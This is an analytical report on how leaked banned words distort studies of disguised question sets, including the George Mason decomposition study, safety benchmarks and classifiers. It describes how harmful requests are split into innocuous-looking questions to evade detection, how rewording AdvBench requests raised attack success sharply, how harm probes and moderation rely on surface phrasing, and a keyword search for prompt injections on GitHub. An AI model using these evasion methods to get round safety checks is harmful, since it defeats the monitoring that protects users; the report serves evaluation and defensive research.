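A leak rate depends on the generated text and on four choices about how to count: which words to ban, what counts as a match, whether to count questions or whole sets, and which outputs to include in the total. Any of these choices can change the rate severalfold for the same text. For example, Kumar and Cummings give "bomb" as one of their banned words but do not list the others or describe how they looked for matches, so nobody else could repeat their count exactly.

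### What counts as a match

Suppose a designer bans "lighthouse" and "light", and a generator returns the five questions in the table below. A substring check looks for the banned letters, even inside a longer word. A whole-word check counts a banned word only when it stands alone. A stem check removes endings such as "-s" and "-ing" from every word and compares what is left. In a meaning check, a person or a model judges whether any word in the question means the same as a banned word.

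| Question | Substring | Whole word | Stem | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How thick are the walls of a lighthouse at the base? | Leak | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| How many lighthouses did one family of engineers build? | Leak | No | Leak | Leak |
| Why do granite walls on a reef lean slightly after a century? | Leak | No | No | No |
| Who lit the wick when the keeper fell ill? | No | No | No | Leak |
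| How much oil did a beacon burn in a winter night? | No | No | No | Leak |
| **Leaks counted** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Close forms count as leaks, so the correct count is three: "lighthouse", "lighthouses" and "lit", which is the past tense of "light". The substring check also gives three, but only because it wrongly counts "slightly" and misses "lit". The stem check misses "lit" as well, because cutting letters from it cannot produce "light". A lemmatiser, which looks up the dictionary form of each word, would find it. The meaning check also counts "beacon", a synonym that was not banned, so its total reflects how explicit the set is about its subject more than whether the generator followed the ban.

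The count depends on the word list as much as on the rule. If the designer bans only "lighthouse", "slightly" no longer triggers a false alarm, but "lit" also stops being a leak, so the correct count falls to two.

Published studies differ in what they count as a leak. Rana's check ignored capitals and matched only whole words, so "Parisian" would not have counted as a use of "Paris". The Taboo rules in *Playpen* exclude even parts of a word. Candussio and colleagues scored 159 Taboo descriptions by people under a loose criterion and a strict one, which also excluded words with the same stem or dictionary form. They found that 0.6% of the descriptions broke the rules under the loose criterion and 9.4% under the strict one, which works out to 1 and 15 descriptions.

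A strict rule can also flag harmless words. One of their Taboo cards banned the Italian phrase "per la miseria", an expression of dismay. The software that blocked banned words during generation split the phrase up and also blocked "per", "la" and unrelated words that begin with the same letters, such as "larghezza" (width). "La" is one of the Italian words for "the", so a leak count based on that list would be useless.

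### Missed words and false alarms

Even a long word list can have large gaps. An early audit, *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (Brack, Schramowski and Kersting, 2023), compared a list of 800 words banned by the image generator Midjourney with I2P, a collection of more than 4,700 prompts that people had written for another image generator, Stable Diffusion. Midjourney's filter would have blocked 34% of the prompts. Of those it would have let through, about 1,100 had at least a 50% chance of producing an inappropriate image in Stable Diffusion.

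Some of those prompts misspelled a banned word. Others used words missing from the list, which had "blood" but not "bleeding", "no shirt" but not "shirtless", and neither "robbery" nor "murder". A stem check would not have connected "bleeding" with "blood". The filter would have blocked almost four times as large a share of the sexual prompts as of the hateful ones, because the list concentrated on sexual terms. The 34% therefore depends on what the list's writers chose to cover as well as on what the prompts contain. It also isn't strictly a leak rate, because the service where people wrote these prompts had no word filter to avoid.

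False alarms were the bigger problem on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched a month of posts for 3,721 phrases that could indicate prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text so that an AI system reading it will follow them. After they removed the output of AI review tools and anything written by a project's owner, 123 matches remained. A manual review found that 116 of these were false positives.

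| Why the match was false | Matches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English, such as "return exactly" or "new instructions" | 53 |
| Security reports and discussions that quoted an attack | 29 |
| Tests of software that detects or removes attacks | 12 |
| Notices against AI, checklists, games and the like | 22 |

Nakibly and Babo gave up on keywords and searched instead for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to AI systems.

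The 94% false-positive share is high largely because prompt injections are rare. If 200 out of 1,000 questions leak, a check that catches every leak and wrongly flags 1% of clean questions will flag 208, eight of them wrongly. If only one in 1,000 leaks, the same check will flag about 11, ten of them wrongly. Also, a phrase on GitHub was only a clue to an attack, whereas a banned word in a test item is itself the fault. The GitHub result is probably a better guide to a designer's search for giveaway phrases than to the accuracy of a whole-word check.

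### From questions to sets

Counting leaks by set rather than by question hides most of the disagreement between matching rules. In the lighthouse example, all four checks find at least one leak, so they all count the set as leaked, but the share of questions they flag ranges from 20% to 80%.

If each question leaks with probability p, and leaks are independent of one another, then a set of k questions contains no leak with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability P that the set leaks, and the formula for working back from sets to questions, are

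$$P=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad p=1-(1-P)^{1/k}$$

For the George Mason sets of five questions, the overall rate of 21.7% implies that about 4.8% of questions leaked. The middle template's rate of 50% implies about 13%, and the other two templates' rate of 5.3% implies about 1.1%. Averaging these three question rates, weighted by the number of sets, gives 5.4% instead of 4.8%. The results differ because the formula is not linear, so it is better to convert each template's rate before averaging.

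The same formula applies to a whole dataset. If each question independently has a 1% chance of leaking, a dataset of 100 questions has a 63% chance of containing at least one leak, so a low rate per question doesn't guarantee a completely clean dataset.

The questions in a set are probably not independent, though, because they share a prompt and one leak can make the next more likely. If a generator uses the banned word in all five questions of one set in ten and never uses it in the other sets, 10% of sets and 10% of questions leak, but the formula would convert the set rate into a question rate of only 2.1%.

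When some questions in a set are more likely to leak than others, the estimate is too high rather than too low, though usually by a smaller amount. For example, if four questions in each set leak 1% of the time and the fifth leaks 20% of the time, the average is 4.8% per question. About 23% of sets will contain at least one leak, which the formula converts to 5.1% per question.

Whether or not leaks are independent, the share of George Mason questions that leaked must be between 4.3%, if each leaking set had one leaking question, and 21.7%, if all five questions in those sets leaked. The estimate of 4.8% is near the bottom of that range because it assumes independence, which implies that few sets have more than one leaking question. Counting the leaking questions directly would give the actual rate.

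### What happens when instructions pile up

A generator that writes a word-free set must follow several instructions at once, such as producing exactly five questions, keeping to the subject, concealing it and avoiding the banned words. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured how well models follow such combinations. It used 36 types of instruction that a program can check by a fixed rule, including writing an exact number of sentences, using no digits, and avoiding a particular letter or word. Another program combined one to 12 of these at random and discarded combinations it found impossible. Fifteen models then answered about 4,500 prompts each.

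With k instructions in the prompt, the average share that the models obeyed was close to

$$72.0\%\times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

The share of individual instructions obeyed fell from 72% for a single instruction to about 41% for eight. The share of responses that obeyed every instruction fell much faster, to 5.7% at eight. GPT-5.5 did best, but its rate of complete success still dropped below half at seven instructions. Twelve of the 15 models dropped below half at three or fewer.

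Vasileva attributes the collapse to failures that are nearly independent and therefore multiply. The correlation between failures on two instructions averaged only 0.067 within a model, which supports this. But multiplying the average success rates underestimates how often models obey every instruction. A model that obeyed each of eight instructions independently 40.7% of the time would obey all eight in 0.08% of responses, and the measured rate was about 75 times higher. One likely reason is that complete successes come mainly from strong models and easy combinations, which the average mixes with weak models and hard combinations.

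Five questions under the same ban are more like repeated attempts at one prompt than different instructions within one response. When three of the models got five attempts at each prompt, their success rate rose only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had been independent, because the models tended to fail in the same way each time. Rana makes a similar allowance for related answers by calculating uncertainty from the number of prompts, not from the 16 answers to each.

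Banning a single word was one of the easiest instructions for the models to follow. They obeyed it 98% of the time when it was the only instruction and 87.4% of the time when there were at least eight. The leak rate therefore rose from about 2% to about 13%, although Vasileva counts the ban among the instructions almost immune to crowding by other instructions.

Some of that increase may not be leaks. Vasileva sorted the failures for a closely related instruction, a ban on one letter, into four kinds. In a genuine violation, the model attempts the task and uses the forbidden letter. In a restatement, it uses the letter while repeating the rule. In a refusal, it uses the letter while explaining that the task is impossible. The fourth kind is errors caused by the treatment of capitals.

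| Model | Failures | Genuine | Restatement | Refusal | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58 | 8 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 431 | 34 | 0 | 397 | 0 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 146 | 72 | 46 | 28 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 204 | 144 | 3 | 56 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 628 | 566 | 30 | 3 | 29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 409 | 409 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 15 models | 5,267 | 4,022 | 210 | 989 | 46 |

GPT-5.4 Pro looks slightly worse than Llama 4 Maverick on the raw count, but it has 34 genuine violations to Maverick's 409. The same confusion can arise with banned words. If a generator introduces five clean questions with "Here are five questions that never mention a lighthouse", a check of the whole output will count a leak. Checking only the questions avoids this.

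Sorting restatements from genuine failures involves some judgment. Vasileva's first classifier found only eight restatements, but inspection showed that four of the five top-ranked "genuine" failures were restatements too. A wider search raised the count to 114 in the paper's description, but to 210 in its table.

Refusals also complicate the choice of denominator. If a designer requests 100 sets, the generator refuses 40 times, and 12 of the 60 sets it writes contain a leak, the leak rate is 12% of requests or 20% of sets. Either figure can be useful, but the designer has to say which one it is. Vasileva left out 340 requests that Anthropic's safety filter stopped before they reached Claude 4.7 Opus, but counted the refusals that the models wrote themselves. In Candussio and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b sometimes used up its reasoning budget before it wrote a description. An empty output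 contains no banned words but shouldn't be counted as a success, and they reported these cases separately.

### Published rates side by side

Some researchers compare generated text with human text instead of reporting a leak rate. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) compares how often the name of a patent's category appears in generated and real patents. The prompts stated the category and did not ban its name, so the result is a baseline for text written without a ban.

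| Study | Writer | Unit | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Cummings | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Set of five questions | "Bomb" and similar words, matching rule not stated | 21.7% |
| Rana | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One-word answer | One word, whole-word match | 5% to 44%, depending on pressure |
| Candussio and colleagues | Gemma-3-4b | Description of up to 30 words | Several words, including shared stems and dictionary forms | 8.8% |
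| Candussio and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | Description of up to 30 words | Several words, including shared stems and dictionary forms | 2.6% |
| Vasileva | 15 models | Whole response | One word, ignoring capitals | 2% with no other instruction, 10% over all prompts |
| Brack and colleagues | People | Image prompt | Any of 800 words, none banned when people wrote the prompts | 34% |
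| Yousefiramandi and Cooney | Six open models | Patent category | The category's name, not banned | At most 1.5 times the rate in real patents, for 58 of 64 categories |

The leak rates in the last column can't be used to rank the models. Mistral's rate, 21.7% of sets, is higher than Gemma's 8.8%, but it converts to 4.8% of questions, which is lower. Neither comparison is fair, because Gemma was describing Taboo words in Italian, with several closely related words banned and a strict matching rule.

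The tasks also differ in semantic pressure, which was very high for many of Rana's prompts. Converting every rate to the same unit would not remove these differences. Ranking the generators would require giving them all the same prompts and banned words, then applying one matching rule to all their outputs.

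## How a leaked word changes human ratings

In the George Mason study, people rated question sets with a banned word about one point more deceptive, on a seven-point scale, than deceptive sets without one. The averages were 5.22 for the 13 leaked sets and 4.23 for the 47 others. Kumar and Cummings take the difference as a sign of how strongly keywords affect people's sense of danger, though they left the leaked sets out of their main analysis because they expected explicit words to distort it.

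The 52 raters were 18 to 65 years old and had no specialised technical knowledge. They worked online without supervision and received a $30 gift card if they answered at least 228 of the 240 survey questions. In the first phase, each person saw a random selection of 100 of the study's 350 questions, one at a time, and rated how likely it was that the author was "trying to deceptively obtain dangerous information". In the second phase, everyone rated each of the 70 sets as a whole, including the ten harmless control sets, on the same question and on whether the set would provide enough information for a dangerous act. The survey shuffled the five questions within a set, except 14% of the time, when it kept the generator's order.

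The two ratings of each set correlated at 0.983, so Kumar and Cummings analysed only the first. Lay readers can hardly judge whether five answers would be enough to build a bomb, so they probably answered both questions from one general impression of danger, which an explicit word could easily influence.

### Why the word is a confound

The study was designed to test whether questions look more suspicious together than apart. For each adherent set, the researchers compared the rating of the whole set with the average rating of its five questions when rated individually. The whole set scored higher by 0.64 points for the seed template, 0.71 for the template after five rounds of optimisation (the middle template) and 0.43 for the template after ten. All three differences are smaller than the one-point gap between leaked and adherent sets.

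A banned word can also create such a difference by itself. Suppose that raters judge how likely it is that someone is secretly asking about a lighthouse, and that they give these invented ratings:

| Set | Average of the five questions alone | Whole set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question says "lighthouse" | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| One question says it | 3.8 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| All five questions say it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 |

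In the second row, four questions score 3 and the explicit one scores 7. The whole set also scores 7 because that one question reveals the subject, so raters don't have to combine the clues. When all five questions name the lighthouse, each is as suspicious as the whole set, and the difference between individual and set scores disappears. Leaks can therefore exaggerate or hide the effect the study was looking for, depending on how many questions in a set contain the word.

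If Kumar and Cummings had kept all 60 generated sets, the average rating would have been about 4.44 instead of 4.23. The comparison between templates would have been distorted more. Half of the middle template's sets leaked, compared with one in 19 for each of the other two. If a leak adds one point to a set's rating, keeping the leaked sets would have raised the middle template's average by 0.5 and the others by only about 0.05. The middle template would have seemed better at deception partly because its questions named the subject more often.

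### How much of the gap comes from the word?

The leaked word may not explain the whole one-point gap. Of the 13 leaked sets, 11 came from the middle template, and raters also found that template's adherent sets the most deceptive. Those 11 sets might have scored above average even without the word.

The possible size of this effect follows from the number of sets. Let a, b and c be the average ratings of adherent sets from the seed template, the middle template and the final one. If the word made no difference, and the leaked sets were otherwise typical of their templates, the gap between leaked and adherent sets would be

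$$\frac{a+11b+c}{13}-\frac{18a+11b+18c}{47}\approx 0.61\left(b-\frac{a+c}{2}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is how far the middle template's adherent sets scored above the average of the other two templates. Each point of this lead would account for about 0.61 points of the gap.

| Lead of the middle template | Part of the 0.99-point gap due to templates | Part left for the word and anything else |
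|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Kumar and Cummings plot the ratings for each template but do not state the averages, so the size of the lead is uncertain. It would have to be about 1.6 points to explain the whole gap, which is a lot on a seven-point scale, so something other than the template probably contributed.

The difference in ratings may arise because the sets in which the generator wrote "bomb" were more direct throughout, rather than from the word itself. A generator that writes "lighthouse" in one question may also be more likely to mention keepers, lamps and ships in the other four, which would make the set more obvious to readers even without the word.

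The existing ratings could help separate these explanations. Comparing the middle template's 11 leaked sets with its 11 adherent ones would remove the difference between templates. The first phase also collected about 15 ratings for each question. If the leaked sets' questions without a banned word scored higher individually than the adherent sets' questions, the leaked sets were more direct in general. Kumar and Cummings say they are preparing the survey data for release, so others may be able to check. With only 11 sets in each group, though, the answer may be imprecise.

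### What raters carry over from earlier items

Raters could still remember the leaked sets even though the analysis excluded them. Everyone saw all 13 in the second phase, and nearly everyone must have seen a banned word before that, because the 100 single questions in the first phase included questions from the leaked sets. Even if each leaked set had only one question with a banned word, a rater would see between three and four of those questions on average in the first phase, and only about 1% of raters would see none.

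The explicit questions could have raised the ratings of the clean ones by revealing what the study was about. Someone who has just read "How tall must a lighthouse be?" will probably not mistake the next question, about Fresnel lenses, for physics homework. But the explicit questions could also have lowered those ratings, because an indirect question may seem innocent after a blatant one.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found that earlier items can shift judgements in both directions. They modelled each rating as

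$$Y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1Y_{t-1}+\beta_2G_t$$

where Y with subscript t is the current rating, Y with subscript t − 1 is the same person's previous rating, and G is a reference rating from experts or from the average of many workers. If people judged every item on its own merits, β₁ would be zero. A positive value means that ratings move towards the previous one, and a negative value means that they move away from it.

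When workers rated the quality of translations, β₁ was 0.030 for the most reliable workers and 0.192 for those who failed the quality checks. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is a yes-or-no task, so it needs a logistic version of the model. In that version, β₁ was −0.169 among workers who agreed with experts at least 60% of the time.

Averaging more raters' scores reduced this bias but did not remove it, because all the raters saw the translations in the same order. With one rater, a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. With 15 raters' scores averaged, the difference was still 0.12. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a separate random order so that these errors cancel out.

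Kumar and Cummings shuffled the questions within each set but do not report the order of the sets. Shuffling the sets separately for each rater would help with effects that carry over from one set to the next. It would help less once a rater has worked out that the study is about bombs, because they will probably remember it until the end.

Ratings also depended on the order of questions within a set. They differed significantly between the generator's original order and the random orders for the seed and middle templates, but not for the final template. An explicit question may therefore have a different effect at the start of a set, where it affects how raters read the next four, than at the end.

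Long surveys can also change how people rate. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed the labels that 908 people gave to 3,000 tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely to be labelled "hate speech" than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom but can't confirm it from their data. Everyone who rated a batch saw its tweets in the same order, which also makes it harder to rule out a flaw in the randomisation.

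The George Mason raters always judged single questions first and sets last. Fatigue may have lowered their ratings of the sets, and familiarity with the subject may have raised them. The differences of 0.43 to 0.71 points between the two phases combine any effects of fatigue and familiarity with the effect of seeing the questions together.

### Does the word matter apart from its meaning?

A banned word may raise suspicion because it reveals the subject, or because people react to the word itself. *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* (Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce, 2011) suggests that people do react to the word itself. In the experiment, 24 volunteers read aloud two strong swear words and a euphemism for each, such as "F-word", as well as the neutral words "glue" and "drum" and the matching terms "G-word" and "D-word". The researchers explained beforehand what each substitute term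 stood for, and measured the electrical activity of the volunteers' skin, which rises with emotional arousal.

The swear words produced a larger response than their euphemisms (t = 2.25, p < 0.05), while the neutral words and their replacements did not differ detectably. The volunteers also said whether each item referred to a swear word, and none made a mistake, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the weaker response to the euphemisms.

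This makes it plausible that people react more strongly to a word such as "bomb" than to a phrase with the same meaning, but is far from proof. The experiment used only two swear words, and saying them aloud while a researcher listens from the next room may be stressful. "Bomb" is not a taboo word, and the George Mason raters could read it silently. Arousal is also different from a judgement about someone's intentions.

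### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A researcher could measure the leaked word's effect on ratings by taking clean question sets and changing a single phrase in each. The lighthouse set at the start of this report already has a suitable question.

| Version | Question |
|---|---|
| Clean | How far out can a sailor see a lamp that stands forty metres above the water? |
| Named | How far out can a sailor see a lighthouse that stands forty metres above the water? |
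| Paraphrased | How far out can a sailor see a coastal warning tower that stands forty metres above the water? |

The other four questions stay the same, so neither the template nor the general directness of the set can explain a difference in ratings. The paraphrased version reveals the subject without the banned word. If the named and paraphrased versions score above the clean one by the same amount, the effect comes from revealing the subject. If the named version scores higher than the paraphrased one, the word itself probably raises ratings further, as long as both versions make the subject equally clear. The researcher can check that they do by asking a separate group to guess the subject from each version.

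No rater should see two versions of the same set, and some raters should never see the word at all. With 40 sets and three groups of raters chosen at random, the plan for the clean and named versions could look like this, again with invented ratings:

| Raters | Sets 1 to 20 | Sets 21 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Clean: 4.0 | Clean: 4.0 |
| Group B | Named: 5.0 | Clean: 4.3 |
| Group C | Clean: 4.3 | Named: 5.0 |

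In groups B and C, naming the lighthouse raises a set's rating by 0.7 points, from 4.3 to 5.0. Group A's rating of 4.0 shows that the clean sets also gained 0.3 points because raters had seen the word elsewhere. This carry-over can't be measured without a group like A, which the George Mason study lacks because all its raters saw leaked sets. Two more groups could see the paraphrase instead of the word.

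Each rater needs a separate random order. If the study also compares single questions with whole sets, one group of people should rate the single questions and another the sets. Some harmless sets containing the word would also help, such as five questions about painting the coast in oils, one of which mentions a lighthouse. Raters who become suspicious of those sets are reacting to the word without considering the other questions.

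The analysis has to account for ratings by the same person being related. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared two groups of 60 and 44 people, one of which first did a task meant to draw on their own experience. That group's average harm rating was 3.12 on a five-point scale, against 2.78 in the other group. Treating all 1,040 ratings as independent gave a p-value of 0.000039 for this difference, but using one average per person gave 0.029, which is much weaker evidence.

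The margin of error also depends on the number of sets. If the effect of the word varies from set to set with a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error would be about 0.3 points with 40 sets and about 0.6 with 13. Both figures leave out the variation between raters. Adding raters makes each set's rating more precise, but testing whether the effect is general requires more sets, preferably covering several target concepts.

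### Language models as stand-in raters

Kumar and Cummings also gave their survey to an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to see whether it could stand in for people. They gave it the questions that each of the 52 participants had seen, three times each. Its ratings clustered towards the centre and varied much less than the human ratings. The distributions of human and model ratings differed significantly in both phases (Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, p = 0.002 for single questions and p < 0.001 for sets). The researchers conclude that studies of subjective judgements lose significant information when a model replaces people.

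The method partly explains the difference in spread. Fifty-two people differ in how readily they suspect others, while 52 runs of GPT-4o all come from the same model, and averaging its repeated answers reduces the variation further. The test also doesn't show whether GPT-4o ranked the sets in the same order as people did. A model that only answered 3, 4 or 5 could still do so, which might be enough for choosing between templates. A rank correlation over the 70 sets would test this, but Kumar and Cummings don't report one. They also don't report GPT-4o's average for the leaked sets, so we don't know how the banned word affected its ratings.

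Even a harmless word can affect more recent models' labels far more than it affects human ratings. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compares the labels of Claude Haiku 5.5 with those of human raters on 1.25 million comments under news articles. Among comments that most human raters considered non-toxic, Haiku called 12% toxic when they did not contain "you" or a similar word, and 51% when they contained at least four such words. Individual human raters called 6% and 10% toxic, respectively, among comments that most of the other raters considered non-toxic.

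Comments with many uses of "you" may also be longer or more argumentative, so these percentages alone don't isolate the word's effect. Yue and Vance therefore changed only the pronouns. Haiku labelled the sentence "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". The lighthouse experiment would use the same kind of matched comparison.

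The bias also changed a conclusion about online conversations. According to Haiku's labels, comments became more toxic deeper in a chain of replies, while the human labels showed toxicity declining slightly. Deeper replies address someone more often, and rewriting "you" in the third person removed two-thirds of the false increase.

Measuring overall agreement with people would not have revealed this problem. In one comparison, Yue and Vance had Haiku and Gemma flag as many comments as the human raters did. Haiku agreed with people better than Gemma did (0.31 against 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only Haiku's labels showed the false increase. A stand-in for human raters on leaked and clean sets could likewise agree reasonably well with people overall and still exaggerate the difference that the leaked word makes.

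Telling a model how to interpret a word may not help much. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, on 300 social media posts that contained slurs. The models had to decide whether each post used the slur as an insult or in a reclaimed sense, such as when members of the targeted group use it with pride. None of the models reliably agreed with raters from the targeted communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Because every post contained a slur, the study measures how well models use context and cannot show how much a slur changes their ratings.

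The wording of the instructions can greatly affect other kinds of judgement. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether chatbot replies were harmful, using 12 versions of the instructions. The share it judged harmful differed by up to 24.2 percentage points between versions. A difference between human and model ratings under one wording may therefore shrink or grow under another.

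## How leaked words change the scores of models and classifiers

A leaked word can reveal the answer to a machine as well as to a human rater. If "lighthouse" appears in some of the disguised lighthouse questions and in none of the ordinary ones, a classifier can correctly label every question containing that word without seeing through any of the disguises. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a system answers correctly by relying on a feature that happens to correlate with the label, and fails when that correlation no longer holds.

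Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, measured how much one word can change a classifier's accuracy. They added "honestly" to none of the one-star reviews in a Yelp dataset, a quarter of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews. Then they trained BERT, an older language model, to predict the stars. BERT was right on 63.4% of new reviews with the same pattern, but on only 36.4% when the pattern was reversed. In the same test on texts labelled with one of four emotions, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%, which is worse than random guessing.

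Larger models of that period depended less on the word but still used it. Llama 3 8B's F1 score on the emotion texts fell from 0.714 to 0.485.

A group of phrases with similar meanings can also act as a shortcut. When Zhou and colleagues drew from 15 such phrases, including "frankly speaking", BERT's accuracy on the Yelp reviews still fell from 63.5% to 44.8%. Deleting "lighthouse" from a training set but not "beacon" may therefore leave much of the shortcut in place.

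The effect weakened quickly as the word became less reliable. When the researchers cut the frequency of "honestly" by a fifth at every rating, its average contribution to BERT's score for five stars fell from 1.58 to 0.53. A leaked word usually appears in far fewer items than "honestly" did. Its presence is enough to identify an item as deceptive, but most deceptive items don't contain it, so a classifier has to learn something else to catch the rest.

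### Alarming phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench

The giveaway phrases that Golchin and Wetter counted in AdvBench and HarmBench may also be shortcuts. In their audit, released in February 2026, openly alarming language was common among the 40 most frequent single words and even more prominent in the two- and three-word phrases. "Steal", for example, recurred in phrases such as "steal confidential information".

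The requests also repeat one another. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 items are near-identical to at least one other item, and at 0.99 over 11% are. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's items are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of maths problems. HarmBench is much less repetitive. At the same 0.85 threshold, 16% of its items are duplicates, compared with 3.5% of its GSM8K sample.

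This repetition makes a safety score seem more reliable than it is. A chatbot that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies too, so 520 refusals show how it responds to far fewer than 520 different requests. If a shared phrase causes the refusals, the chatbot can pass every test request that contains it.

When Golchin and Wetter rewrote AdvBench's harmful requests without the alarming language, the requests' mean success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. The rewriting changed more than the words, so the increase can't be attributed to the words alone. Golchin and Wetter also both work for Labelbox, a data company that may have a commercial interest in showing that free public test sets are poor.

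The audit is good evidence that these benchmarks depend on cues, but it isn't evidence of keyword leakage, because nobody had told a generator to leave those words out.

Alarming words are only part of the problem. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts using a language model's internal activations. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually scored above 95% on the same task.

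The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. On AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes still classified between 64% and 79% of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the prompts as harmless. So the probes had learned to rely on how the benchmarks phrase requests, and removing the dangerous words did not fix this. A test set with no banned words could have the same weakness if one prompt template gave all its items a recognisable style.

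Current moderation systems still have trouble telling harmful texts from harmless ones that look similar. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems, from a plain keyword list to two recent guard models (models that screen text for harm). The systems had to rank harmful texts above harmless look-alikes in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in every language except Arabic and romanised Hindi. Two of the three authors work for a company, Tuteliq, and the test doesn't isolate the effect of single words. But *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model, also lists that model's sensitivity to harmless trigger words as something to fix.

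### The George Mason detector

Kumar and Cummings kept the 13 leaked sets as deceptive examples for their automatic detector. They argue that a set containing the word "bomb" is still an attempt to get dangerous information, and that the worry about biasing human raters doesn't apply to a program. Keeping the leaked sets makes sense if the aim is to catch as many attempts as possible. It is less suitable for testing their main hypothesis, that hidden intent spread over several questions leaves a recognisable geometric pattern, because the intent was not hidden in 13 of the 60 deceptive sets.

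The detector is a small neural network that receives seven numbers for each question set. Four describe how similar the questions are to one another (the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum), and one, called linearity, measures how nearly their embeddings lie along a line. Only the remaining two, angular coverage and the distance ratio, use the topic. The distance ratio is

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{\min_i\lVert e_i-t\rVert}{\max_i\lVert e_i-t\rVert}$$

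where e with subscript i is the embedding of a question and t is the embedding of the topic. It divides the distance of the closest question by that of the farthest one. With embeddings of length 1, a similarity of s corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2s), which gives these results for some invented similarities:

| Five questions | Similarity to "build a lighthouse" | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|
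| Unrelated to lighthouses | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Indirect questions about lighthouses | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.89 |
| The same, but one names the lighthouse | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.53 |
| All five name the lighthouse | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.89 |

A set with one explicit question stands out far more than a set with only indirect ones. If all five questions are explicit, the ratio returns to its original level. Angular coverage changes less predictably because it depends only on the two questions that lie in the most similar directions from the topic, and a leaked question may not be one of them. The detector could therefore have used leaks, but its design doesn't require it to.

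Kumar and Cummings trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, which included 18 deceptive and 45 harmless sets. They also tested it on reworded questions and on sets cut to their first three questions.

| Test version | Deceptive sets caught, of 18 | Harmless sets passed, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 41 |
| Reworded | 14 | 40 |
| First three questions only | 16 | 36 |
| Reworded and shortened | 18 | 39 |

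The abstract gives a recall (the share of deceptive sets caught) of 0.89 for the original, reworded and shortened versions, but 14 out of 18 is 0.78. The detector did best on the version that should have been hardest, which suggests that a difference of two or four sets is mostly noise. The 95% Wilson interval for recall on the original version is 67% to 97%.

None of these results is reported without the leaked sets. A random split would put about four of them among the 18 deceptive test sets (18 × 13/60 = 3.9), although anything from one to seven would be unsurprising. If there were four and the detector caught them all, it caught 12 of the 14 adherent sets, or 86%, compared with the 89% reported for all 18. If there were seven, it caught 9 of 11, or 82%. So the leaked sets in the test can't have raised the recall by much.

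The effect of leaked words on training is harder to estimate. About nine of the 42 deceptive training sets would have contained a banned word. The detector may have learned less from the other 33 as a result, or it may have benefited from more examples. The rewording test doesn't help, because the rewording had to preserve at least 80% of the words and probably left most banned words in place. Shortening the sets would have removed any banned word in the last two questions, but the paper doesn't report where the leaks occurred.

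### What an ablation would show

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system or its data and measure what changes. For this detector, they would train one version with the leaked sets and another without them, then test both on leaked and adherent sets separately.

| Training data | Test sets | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| With leaked sets | Leaked | Are explicit sets easier to catch? |
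| With leaked sets | Adherent | How well does the existing detector find hidden intent? |
| Without leaked sets | Adherent | Can it learn hidden intent from indirect questions alone? |
| Without leaked sets | Leaked | Does what it learned also work on explicit questions? |

The top two rows require only a separate count of results that Kumar and Cummings already have, with no new training. For the other rows, a fair comparison would also include a version trained without nine randomly chosen adherent sets, since any detector may get worse with fewer examples. Because one test split has about 14 adherent sets, they would have to repeat the split many times to get a usable answer.

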